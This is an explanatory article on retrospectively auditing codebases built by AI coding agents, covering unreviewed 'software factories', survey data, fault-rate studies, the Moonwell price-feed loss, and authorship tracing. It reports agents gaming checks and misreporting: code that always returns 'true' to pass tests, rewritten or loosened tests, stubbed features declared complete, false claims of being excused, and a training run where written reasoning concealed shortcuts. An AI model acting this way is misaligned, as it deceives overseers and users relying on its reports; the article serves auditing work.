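# Auditing large codebases written by AI agents after they were built

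## What a retrospective audit is, and why some software has never been read

A retrospective audit is a systematic examination of software that is already complete and in use. Its purpose is to find out what the code does, which faults it contains and how far users can rely on it. The auditor works on a codebase, which consists of all the software's source files, its tests and the build scripts that turn source code into a runnable program. Codebases range from a few thousand lines to millions. Such audits are older than AI, but they have a new use because AI models now write a large part of new software, and some of it goes into use before any person has read it.

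Programmers ordinarily read each other's code before it goes into use. They save their work as commits, each of which records one change to the codebase with its author, its date and a short message. A programmer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge commits into the shared version of the software that colleagues build on and customers eventually run. Before the merge, a second programmer does a code review, reading the proposal and approving it, rejecting it or asking for changes. The test suite runs at about the same time. It is a collection of small programs, each of which gives part of the software a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Review catches some faults, and it also means that at least two people have thought about each change, which matters later to an auditor.

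A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and changes code with little human input. Someone asks for a feature in plain language, and the agent opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It can do this much faster than a person can read the result. Some companies handle the backlog of unread code with AI reviewers, which are models that look for faults in a separate context from the agent that wrote the code. Others accept changes with less reading, or none.

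Most of the faults an auditor finds in a codebase are accidents. A programmer or an agent misunderstood a requirement or forgot an unusual input, and the program crashes or gives a wrong answer. If an attacker can exploit the fault, it is a vulnerability, whether or not anyone intended it. A backdoor is hidden functionality that gives unauthorised access or power to someone who knows the trigger. Sabotage is a deliberate change that makes software fail or mislead while appearing to be ordinary work. Telling an accident from a backdoor or sabotage requires knowing the intent, which source code does not show. A missing check on a login page looks the same whether it was left out through haste or by design, so an auditor can often establish that the check is missing, but much less often why.

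### A software factory without reviewers

StrongDM sells software that controls which of a company's computer systems each person can access. In February 2026 its AI team published an account of building security software with nobody reading the code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) says that people in this "software factory" must neither write nor review code. It adds that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the fragments of text AI companies bill for, has room for improvement.

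The three-person team started in July 2025 with a ban on hand-written code and did not get very far until it added tests. Then the agents found shortcuts. They wrote code that returns "true" whatever happens, which passes a narrowly written test and does nothing useful. Tests stored in the codebase had a second weakness, since an agent can rewrite a test to fit the code. The team's answer was the scenario, an end-to-end description of something a user wants to do, often kept outside the codebase. An AI model judges how each run through a scenario turned out, and the team sums up the judgements in a figure it calls satisfaction:

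$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{\text{runs that probably satisfy the user}}{\text{all runs observed, over all scenarios}}$$

To get enough runs, the team built working replicas of the outside services its software depends on, such as Okta (which handles logins), Slack and Google Drive. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the replicas, including failures that would be dangerous to provoke in the real services.

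The programmer Simon Willison had visited the team in October 2025 and seen working demonstrations of all this. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, was impressed by the replicas, which agents had built from the services' public documentation. He was surprised by the choice of product, since security software is the last thing one would expect a team to build from unreviewed code. He thought the hidden scenarios resembled an outside testing team, which is expensive but has a good record. In his view, perhaps the most consequential open question in software development is how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests. He also doubted the economics, and found the method far less interesting if it cost about $20,000 a month per engineer.

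Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* is harsher. Its main technical objection is that tests are useful because the person who writes them makes different mistakes from the person who wrote the code, and that this difference shrinks when the same sort of AI model does both jobs, so both may miss the same problem. The essay doesn't measure how often that happens, so the objection is best treated as a reasonable hypothesis. Its legal objection is that responsibility becomes hard to trace when nobody looked at the work (the section on costs and claims covers what the law requires). The essay also argues that no audit method covers agent-built software tested against replicas, and that when such software fails, nobody will know why. That last prediction goes too far, because people can still read the code after a failure, even if nobody has read it before.

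The satisfaction figure is also an average, which hides rare faults. If a serious fault spoils two of the 10,000 runs the team observes, satisfaction drops by only 0.02 percentage points. A backdoor that no scenario triggers does not lower it at all. The figure may be a good guide to whether customers will find the product useful, but an auditor looking for rare or deliberate faults learns little from it.

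StrongDM is an extreme case, and several others are milder. A Place for Mom, an American company that helps families find care for older relatives, has run its Grace platform since November 2025, and agents built it from the first commit. According to AAIF's *Code is cheap proof is the bottleneck*, the team merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months, about nine a day, after a ten-stage review by agents. On a smaller scale, some people build an application by prompting and never open the code, a practice known as vibe coding. For DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), researchers at Columbia University studied hundreds of failures in more than 15 such applications. They trace hidden bugs and silent failures to the user describing what is on the screen while the agent works from code the user has not seen. The million-line port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs,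 is far larger than any of these and has its own section below.

### How much code goes in without being understood

Most of the figures here come from surveys backed by companies that sell remedies for the problem the surveys describe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a recent LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In that survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it enters the codebase, so wholly unread code is probably still the exception in established engineering teams. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that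 the code ran and passed its tests. At 47% of respondents' organisations, coding agents review code they wrote themselves. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review.

*81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) comes from TestMu AI, formerly LambdaTest, which sells an AI platform for software testing. The 81% counts teams that did this once along with teams that do it daily, so it is a poor guide to how much code is involved. For an auditor, a more useful result in the same release is that only 41% of teams run automated checks on AI-written code before merging it, while AI already writes more than half of the production code at 40% of teams.

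The nearest thing to an estimate of the amount of unread code comes from a survey commissioned by Undo, which sells tools that record a program's run so that engineers can replay it. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). In July and August 2026, it surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. They reported that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineering teams fully understand it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*), though it is hard to see how a manager would measure this.

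LeadDev's 82% concerns review before a merge, while an older survey by Sonar asked about developers' own habits before a commit, so the two surveys' figures can both be right. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, collected 1,149 responses in October 2025. According to its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), only 48% of the developers always verified AI-generated code before committing it, and 96% did not fully trust it. Neither survey tested whether reviewers could explain the changes, so an auditor should treat a recorded approval as weak evidence that anyone understood the code.

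### What the auditor lacks, and what is left

If a person wrote the code, the auditor can ask them what an odd-looking function is for. An agent's working session ends with the task. The auditor can show the function to the same model in a new session, but the model will be interpreting the code as any other reader would, not recalling why it was written that way, and its explanation may be fluent and wrong.

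Auditors also have little or no record of what the code was intended to do and why. Human teams leave traces of their reasoning in review comments and in arguments over rejected designs. Unreviewed code has no such comments, and its commit messages are usually the agent's own summaries. The agents' transcripts can fill part of the gap if the company kept them. StrongDM's team has released a system of about 32,000 lines of code that, according to Willison, stores conversation histories and tool outputs in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

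The third gap is that no reader understands the whole codebase. Undo's technology chief, Mark Williamson, argues in Stokel-Walker's article that an engineer who has to maintain code that an agent produced in seconds may never acquire the detailed knowledge that the code's author used to have. Reviewers often lack it too, and in the LeadDev survey only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. Old software has the same problem. *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo's CTO isn't worried* (Deslandes, 2026) describes costly bugs in code written 30 years ago by engineers whom nobody can now find. But that code has at least had 30 years of use in which to fail, unlike software that agents wrote last month.

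The auditor does have the history, the tests, the specification and the running program, but each needs some caution. The history lists every commit and can show whether a test changed together with the code it was meant to check. It can also be very long. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data that the analytics company Faros AI gathered from 22,000 developers, in which code churn, the rate at which teams rewrite or discard recent code, rose by 861% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. When churn is high, much of the history concerns code that no longer exists.

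Tests record what a person or agent expected the software to do, but they are sometimes missing. In a 2026 survey by Tricentis, which sells testing tools, 60% of organisations reported deploying untested code, and 30% blamed the volume of AI-generated code, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *60% of Global Organizations Deploying Untested Code Despite AI Advancements*. Where tests exist, the "true" episode at StrongDM is a reason to read them before trusting them.

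The specification may be the best evidence of intent in a codebase of this kind, because it is the part people worked on. One of StrongDM's public releases consists only of three text files that describe a coding agent in detail, for the user's own agent to turn into code. An auditor can compare a specification with the code and question anything the code does that the specification didn't call for. But the comparison can't settle whether behavior the specification leaves out was intended, and most specifications leave out a good deal. Running the program shows what it does, but only on the inputs somebody tries.

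### Three measures of a search

Any method of finding faults, from a scanning program to a human expert, misses some faults and raises some false alarms. Suppose a codebase contains 1,000 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), and 20 of them have a real fault. A method examines all 1,000 and reports 50 of them as faulty.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions | 15 | 5 | 20 |
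| Clean functions | 35 | 945 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the method finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags, here 35 of 980, or 3.6%. The false discovery rate is the share of its reports that are wrong, here 35 of 50, or 70%. The last two rates describe the same 35 mistakes, but the false positive rate makes the method look much more accurate. They are easy to confuse, and people who write about code-scanning tools often say "false positive rate" when they mean the share of wrong reports.

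The false discovery rate also depends on how common faults are. If *p* is the share of items that are faulty, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + rp}$$

In a codebase where only 4 functions in 1,000 are faulty, the same method finds 3 of them and wrongly flags about 36 clean ones, so 92% of its reports are wrong even though the method is no worse than before. Searching for a backdoor is an extreme case, since a million lines of code may contain only one, or none.

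Of the three measures, an auditor can determine only the false discovery rate directly, by checking each report. Calculating recall requires the total number of real faults (20 in the table), which nobody knows for a real codebase. Researchers therefore test methods on code with known faults that they planted or that earlier work had catalogued. An auditor who applies the resulting recall figure to a new codebase assumes that its faults are about as hard to find as those in the experiment.

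## Setting the scope: which faults to expect and which parts to examine first

Even a large team cannot read a million lines closely, so an auditor begins by deciding what to read first. This choice affects the audit's accuracy as well as its cost, because methods of finding faults tend to produce mostly false alarms in code where faults are rare. For each part of the codebase, the auditor has to estimate how likely a serious fault is and how much harm it could do. Both are hard to estimate when nobody knows the code, but there is published guidance on harm, and researchers have begun to measure likelihood.

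### Drawing up the list

The audit starts with an inventory of the code, the configuration files, the scripts that build and release the software, and the third-party packages it depends on. Packages need particular care when an agent chose them. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, warns that AI models frequently suggest packages that do not exist. Attackers watch for these invented names and publish malicious packages under them. An auditor should look closely at any package that is very new, has few downloads, or has a single maintainer with no other packages. Models also tend to suggest old versions with known vulnerabilities. These are easier to find because free tools can check a list of packages against public databases.

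The auditor then marks every place where outside data enters the program, such as a login form or a file upload, and follows the code inward from there to see what outsiders can reach. Finally, the auditor notes what each part controls. Code that grants permissions, moves money, stores passwords and keys, or installs updates comes first in the review, because a fault there can expose everything else. The US standards agency NIST used similar criteria in 2021 to define critical software for the federal government, including software that runs with elevated privileges or manages them, and software that controls access to data.

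Suppose an online shop's codebase has 85,800 lines. The auditor scores each part from 1 to 3 for how directly outsiders can reach it and from 1 to 3 for how much harm a fault there could do, then multiplies the two scores.

| Part | Lines | Reach | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login and permissions | 9,000 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Payments and refunds | 12,000 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Release and update scripts | 600 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
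| Photo uploads | 4,000 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Exchange-rate settings | 200 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Product pages | 60,000 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The top four parts come to 25,600 lines, or 30% of the codebase. These scores are crude, since they are guesses and a 3 is not exactly three times as bad as a 1. They are useful mainly because the auditor has to write down why a part is examined late, so a colleague can object. Reading a random sample from the bottom of the list is also worthwhile, because the ranking may be wrong and someone could have planted a backdoor in a low-ranked part.

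In agent-written code, a few parts that an auditor of older software might leave until late need earlier attention. OWASP wrote its cheat sheet for teams that check each change as it arrives, but most of the advice also works in a later audit. Agents routinely edit files unrelated to the task, including release scripts and tests, and reviewers focused on the requested feature miss the extra edits. OWASP calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding, though it gives no figures. Release scripts matter most here because they run automatically with high privileges.

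Tests are also worth examining early, because agents sometimes rewrite a failing test to fit the code, loosen what it checks, or delete it. When they have done so, the code that the test used to check probably has a fault. The files of standing instructions that many coding agents read at the start of each session are worth reading early too. They are usually short, and a bad instruction in one can affect all the code that agents wrote afterwards.

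### How faulty agent-written code is

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) summarises several early studies that found many vulnerabilities in AI-written code. In 2022, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot suggested in their tests. In 2023, Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. Both experiments concerned short pieces of code from tools that completed a programmer's text or answered questions, and did not repeatedly run, test and correct the code as an agent does. The results are now mostly of historical interest, and an auditor should not use the 40% as an estimate for a codebase from 2026.

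In a study published in September 2026, Shafique and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested something much closer to current practice. They had agents rebuild ten standard Linux programs in C, including grep (which searches text), less (which displays text a page at a time) and make (which builds other software). The agents' versions ranged from about 400 lines to nearly 20,000. The main agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked from the published manuals. They could not look at or run the original programs, although the source code may have been in the model's training data.

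The work had five stages. Agents turned the manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, designed the program, and then wrote it one feature at a time. A fresh agent compared the result with the manual, and another searched it for security faults with the debugging tools a human engineer would use. After each round of repairs, agents compared the program with the manual again before the next security search. The smallest programs needed one or two security searches, while `make` needed fourteen.

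The researchers then compared these programs with the latest human-written versions by fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs to provoke failures. They used 4,280 random test cases, totalling about 12 gigabytes. They also used AFL++, a fuzzing tool that favours inputs which reach new parts of the program, though it did not work with the `less` utility. Some AFL++ runs lasted for days. A program failed if it crashed or hung. The researchers traced each failure to a line of code, so that multiple inputs triggering the same bug counted once.

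| Distinct failures in ten programs | Human-written | Agent-written |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Hangs | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 5 |
| Of these, caused by outside libraries | 6 | 3 |

Shafique and colleagues write that the agents' code was less likely to have memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, but more likely to hang. The claim about hangs is true only as a share of failures (three of five, against four of nineteen), since the agents' versions had slightly fewer hangs in total.

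The five failures look even milder on closer inspection, because the agents introduced only one of them. Three came from outside libraries that the human-written versions also use. A fourth, in the calculator dc, affects both versions, because a short input can require computing a number with hundreds of thousands of digits. The fifth is in ptx, which produces an index of the words in a text. The agents chose a method whose running time can grow with the square of the file size, although the researchers had explicitly told them to avoid methods that used more computing resources than necessary. A 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks took more than ten minutes.

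An auditor should be careful about applying this result to an unread codebase. The finished programs had few memory errors, but the drafts had many. In `less`, the security search found out-of-bounds reads and more than 200 uses of uninitialized memory. The low final count is therefore a result of the whole process, including the repeated searches, and a codebase whose agents skipped those searches may well contain such errors.

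Some of the advantage also came from the agents' programs supporting fewer features. One input crashes dash, the human-written command shell, but causes only a syntax error in the agents' version, which does not support the construction involved. The agents' file-transfer program avoids a crash because it silently discards characters outside the basic English set. Both cases count as successes in fuzzing, though not for a user who needs those features.

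Missing features were the larger problem, and fuzzing cannot detect them. The agents' version of `less` accepted eleven command-line options but ignored them. Four audits by AI models missed this, as did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. The agents' `make` passed every test the agents had written and more than 20 comparisons with its manual, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers discovered this by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other real software packages, and the repairs took about another week. Agents also declared features complete when they had written only a stub, or falsely claimed that someone had excused them from a feature. Auditors therefore have good reason to try the features a customer depends on before reading much code, and to give little weight to an agent's own reports of progress.

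People did much of this work. The researchers wrote the agents' standing instructions and tested programs by hand, and a human operator decided what to do where the manual was unclear. If the tests didn't settle the question either, the operator could run the original program to see what it did. Few companies building something new have a finished version to consult. Shafique and colleagues conclude that reliable software from agents requires careful practice and human supervision. Their experiment supports this as an account of how they got good results, but it had no unsupervised group, so it doesn't show how much worse the programs would have been without supervision.

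Shafique and colleagues cite a less favourable result from a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, in which agents added features to existing codebases. The best agent produced a correct and secure solution only 23.8% of the time. The other 76.2% includes solutions that did not work, so it is not a vulnerability rate. The benchmark also covers only memory errors and recreates situations in which vulnerabilities had once arisen, which probably makes it harder than everyday work. The two results are still consistent, because agents are much better suited to writing a small program with a complete manual and many rounds of checking than to changing a large system that someone else designed. Large codebases grow mostly through such changes, so an auditor would be unwise to expect the Wisconsin figures.

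Some faults neither crash a program nor look like vulnerabilities. For example, a change can pass its tests but ignore a convention that the rest of the system relies on. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, is meant to assess whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria include test quality and whether the change stays within its task.

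Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the standards stricter in October. Its model solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Of the six models that Cognition compared on both versions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores are weighted totals over many criteria, with zero for any solution that fails an essential criterion, so they don't measure the share of changes that a maintainer would merge.

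The comparison between versions may be more useful to an auditor. Opus 5.5 led xAI's Grok 4.7 by 7 points on version 1.1 and by 17 on version 2.0, which suggests that the choice of model matters more for large changes than for small ones. If the history shows which model made a large change, the auditor has reason to examine that change earlier or later. Cognition adds that models struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of a change. The company sells a coding agent, so it has little reason to exaggerate those weaknesses.

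### A wrong price at Moonwell

A loss in February 2026 at Moonwell, a lending service that runs on blockchains, shows how much damage a fault in meaning can do. Borrowers deposit one cryptocurrency as security for a loan in another. If the security loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the security in return. Moonwell's software calculates the security's value from outside price feeds.

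One of the currencies it accepts is cbETH, which represents a holding of ether (ETH) together with the rewards it has earned. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH at the time, so its price in dollars took one multiplication:

$$1.12\ \text{ETH} \times \$1{,}960\ \text{per ETH} \approx \$2{,}200$$

On 15 February, a routine Moonwell update named the wrong price feed for cbETH in a configuration file. According to BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026), the new feed gave only the exchange rate between cbETH and ETH, but Moonwell's software treated it as a price in dollars. The software therefore valued a coin worth $2,200 at $1.12. Automated traders immediately began repaying small amounts of debt in exchange for the collateral, and they took 1,096 cbETH. Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million in loans that nobody would repay. The liquidations affected 181 users, according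 to The Cryptonomist (2026).

Rekt's *Moonwell*, by an anonymous writer, describes how the change was approved. GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers approved the change, and holders of Moonwell's voting tokens then passed it with 99.1% of the vote. None of the tests checked whether a price was plausible. The update included a check that prices were above zero, but $1.12 passes that check. Moonwell's risk manager cut the borrowing limit within four minutes, but correcting the feed required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

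The change became notorious because its commit message lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Rekt concludes that the AI made the error, but its account does not establish this. The choice of feed is not among the contributions it attributes to Claude, which include the check for prices above zero and the removal of an unused line. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* says only that an AI tool developed at least part of the change. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often agents make such mistakes, but much better evidence that a simple mistake can pass an AI reviewer, human reviewers and a test suite when none of them checks a number against real-world data.

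An auditor could have found the fault by checking the unit of each configured price and looking up the market price of cbETH. Auditors should also give priority to parts of the software that have failed before, and Web3 Is Going Just Great notes that a different mispriced asset had cost Moonwell almost $3.7 million in November 2025.

The scoring in the shop example would have missed this. It gives the exchange-rate settings a 1 for reach because outsiders can't edit them. Outsiders couldn't edit Moonwell's choice of feed either, but anyone could trade on the wrong price as soon as the software used it. Reach should therefore also cover outsiders who can act on what a part produces, even if they can't send it any input. If the shop's customers can pay in whichever currency they like, its exchange-rate settings, which are only 200 lines long, should score 3 and move from joint last to joint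 first.

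## Tracing where the code and the built program came from

Once the auditor has decided what to examine first, it helps to know who or what produced that code and whether the program customers run was built from the source code being audited. The record of both is the software's provenance. With a good record, an auditor can look up which model wrote a function, which employee supervised the model and what that employee asked for. But someone has to keep the record as the work is done, and routine maintenance of the codebase can destroy it.

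### Signatures, labels and session logs

Most teams record their commits with Git, which accepts whatever author name and email address the user has typed into its settings, so these are weak evidence of who wrote the code. A signed commit is stronger evidence because it carries a digital signature made with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that someone with access to the private key made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. But agents often run on a developer's computer with the developer's permissions, including the use of that key. The auditor can then learn from the signature whom to ask about the code, but not whether the developer or the agent wrote it.

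Labels in commit messages are the usual evidence that an agent took part. On GitHub, a commit message can credit additional authors in lines beginning "Co-authored-by", and many agents add themselves this way. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched for these lines regardless of capitalisation, because it varies between agents, and also looked for agents' names in the author field. A label is fairly good evidence, since people rarely have a reason to credit an agent that did nothing.

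A missing label is much weaker evidence of who wrote the code than a label is. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that users of Claude Code can replace its label with any text, and that users of Cursor can turn the label off. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. If labelled commits become rarer halfway through a codebase's history, the cause may be a software update rather than a return to writing code by hand. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of the pull requests classed as human in a large research dataset contained a disclosure that an agent had helped.

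People also disagree about whether an agent wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines without any agent label. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said AI tools had only completed lines. Nobody can tell from the commits who was right. Even a correct label doesn't identify which lines the agent wrote, because it covers a whole commit or pull request and people often revise the agent's code. In a study that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code underwent further changes.

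A session log holds far more detail than a label. It can contain the original request, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the errors it met, which makes it the best available substitute for asking the author. But anyone with access can edit an ordinary log, so in that respect it is weaker than a signature. Log formats also differ between agents. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, February 2026) proposes a common format that joins the conversation to a record of the code it produced.

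### Why an agent's written reasoning is incomplete evidence

Session logs often include the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. An auditor can search this text for admissions, such as a plan to make a test pass without fixing the fault. Finding no admissions is weak evidence that the agent took no shortcuts, as an accident at Google illustrates.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the run to 36.4% at the end. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, while words about shortcuts in the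 reasoning became 61% less common. In a comparable run without the reasoning visible, the use of these words stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline.

An auditor who found every admission in the reasoning would have caught 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start of that run and 63.6% at the end. Those percentages should not be applied to other models. An auditor outside the AI company can't tell whether the agent's training included a similar accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such accidents at Anthropic ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning). It argues that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. That would also make it harder for an auditor to tell sabotage from carelessness.

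Some reasoning may never reach the log. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI designed its Astra model to use a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. The commands and file changes in a log are therefore better evidence than the explanations around them.

### Recording authorship line by line

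Git's blame command lists the last commit to change each line of a file. As Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, this does not show whether a person, an AI or both made the change. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), the draft standard that Thoughtworks was assessing, is meant to add that information. Each record gives a file's name, ranges of lines, the model that wrote them and a link to the conversation, and classes each contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. To trace line 50, an auditor uses blame to find the commit that last changed it, opens the record for that commit and looks up the range that includes the line.

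Version 0.1.0, from January 2026, does not define where a company should store the records or what should happen to them when programmers reorganise the history, which they do routinely. A squash merge combines all the commits in a pull request into one, and a rebase replays commits on top of a newer version of the code. Both create new commits with new identifiers, so a record attached to an old identifier is not linked to the new commit unless a tool moves it.

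Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, is meant to solve this. It takes a snapshot after each edit by an agent, marks the changed lines as AI-written and attaches this record to the commit as a note. When programmers squash, rebase or copy commits, Git AI rewrites the notes to match, typically within a tenth of a second. The project lists a few operations the tool does not handle, including Git's command for renaming files.

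Git AI's *Changelog* shows that such records can be wrong without anyone noticing. Several teams found that squash merges and rebases had lost authorship notes or attached them to the wrong code. When the makers of Copilot, Codex and Cursor renamed some of their agents' editing tools, Git AI silently stopped tracking those edits until its developers updated it. Another bug counted lines between two AI edits as human. The developers have fixed these problems, but records from before the fixes may still contain the errors. An auditor should find out which version was running when, and treat "human" in such a record as "no AI edit recorded".

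On Git AI's hosted platform, only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript. This protects employees' privacy, but an auditor may have to get a transcript from someone who has left the company.

Some operations erase more of the code's history than others. Squashing removes the original commits and their signatures from the main history, though labels survive if the merge copies them into the new commit message. Code that someone pastes into another codebase arrives without its history. Agent Trace allows for a hash of each passage, a short fingerprint computed from its content, which can match an identical copy elsewhere. A formatter, which tidies spacing and line breaks automatically, may change the hash, and it makes blame point to the formatting commit instead of the original one. The auditor can often correct the blame result, because Git can ignore changes in spacing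 and skip commits that the auditor names.

### Guessing authorship from style

If no record exists, the auditor can try a classifier, a program that estimates from style whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Git AI's developers reject classifiers and rely on agents to mark what they write. That is sensible for new code, but it doesn't help with code that already exists.

Horikawa and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 open-source codebases, removed the agents' labels and tested several classifiers on codebases not used to train them. The best classifier ranked a randomly chosen agent commit above a randomly chosen human one 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But labelled agent commits made up only about 6% of real commits, and at that rate only 33.2% of the commits the classifier flagged came from agents.

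That figure needs some interpretation. Horikawa and colleagues counted every unlabelled commit as human, so some of the apparent false alarms may be agents' work without a label. The low share of agent commits matters too. The result implies that the classifier was about eight times as likely to flag an agent's commit as a human's. If it did equally well in a codebase where agents had made half the commits, the share of correct flags would be

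$$\frac{8 \times 0.5}{8 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} \approx 89\%$$

This looks much better, but in a codebase that agents wrote almost entirely, a flag adds little to what the auditor already knew.

The classifiers also relied more on how agents describe their work than on the work itself. In a typical codebase, a commit message from Claude Code had 73 words and a human one had 10. When the classifiers were given only the code changes, correct rankings fell to 72%, so a squash merge that replaces a long message can remove much of the evidence. The classifiers did poorly on unfamiliar agents. One trained without Claude Code commits ranked them correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. For Copilot, correct rankings fell from 83% to 61% within ten months as fewer of its commits carried a standard message from squash merges, but later recovered.

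Other studies report higher scores for easier tasks. *AgenTag* achieved an F1 score of 0.89 at separating agents' pull requests from people's. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Because the study used equal numbers of agents' and people's pull requests, false alarms look rarer than they would be where agents are uncommon. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) used 33,580 examples and achieved an F1 score of 0.972 at identifying which of five known agents had made a pull request. This could help an auditor who knows that agents wrote the code and wants to know which ones, as long as the list of candidates is complete.

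Some classifiers examine the code alone, so they still work on files that have lost their history. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained one to find files that an AI had written in whole or in part. To measure false alarms, the researchers ran it on 19,445 files from codebases created before 2022, when few programmers had AI assistance.

| What the classifier judges | Share of human-written items it wrongly flags |
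|---|---|
| Whole file | 0.55–0.81% |
| Block of 8 or 16 lines | 8.9–9.9% |
| Single line | 17.3% |

The detector would wrongly mark about 170 lines as AI-written in a 1,000-line file written by a person. Xu and colleagues warn that, for this reason, highlighted lines need separate calibration, and that false alarms are much more common in some programming languages than in others.

Keeping the false positive rate for whole files at 1% meant that the best version found only 48% of the files with AI-written parts. It did worst where the AI had filled gaps in a human's file. Standardising the layout of the code reduced its accuracy only slightly, but removing comments, the notes that programmers write beside code, cut the share of files that one version detected from 47% to 21%. On a collection of files from another research group, the best version found 14.5% before retraining and 94% after.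 An auditor has no labelled examples from the company's codebase to retrain on, so the lower figure is more relevant.

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that classifiers can help decide which commits to review first but cannot replace a record. That seems right, because classifier results are too unreliable to include in an audit's findings, especially to support an accusation that a particular developer concealed the use of AI.

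### Tracing published vulnerabilities back to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* uses authorship labels to find out which known vulnerabilities came from AI-written code. It starts from public security advisories, including entries in the CVE list, an international catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours*, the tool uses blame to trace the faulty code back to the commit that introduced it, then checks that commit for more than 15 signs of AI tools, such as co-author labels and the email addresses of automated accounts. The entries on the project's page list an AI model, GPT-5.4, as the verifier.

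The latest count on that page covers 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026. Out of 46,831 advisories, the project had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly counts of 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March 2026. The increase could reflect more faulty AI-written code, more AI-written code overall or more labelling, and the counts alone don't show how much each contributed.

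The count of 78 is a lower bound, so dividing it by 46,831 to get 0.2% does not give the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. The page lists a fix for only 24% of the advisories, and without a fix it is hard to know which lines to trace. The project also misses cases where AI labels are missing. When the count was 74, Hanqing Zhao of the project told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that it was a lower bound and not a ratio. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent program that appears to be largely vibe-coded but has lost most traces of AI. It has more than 300 security advisories, and the project could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. If agents wrote most of OpenClaw, the method missed the great majority of its AI-related vulnerabilities.

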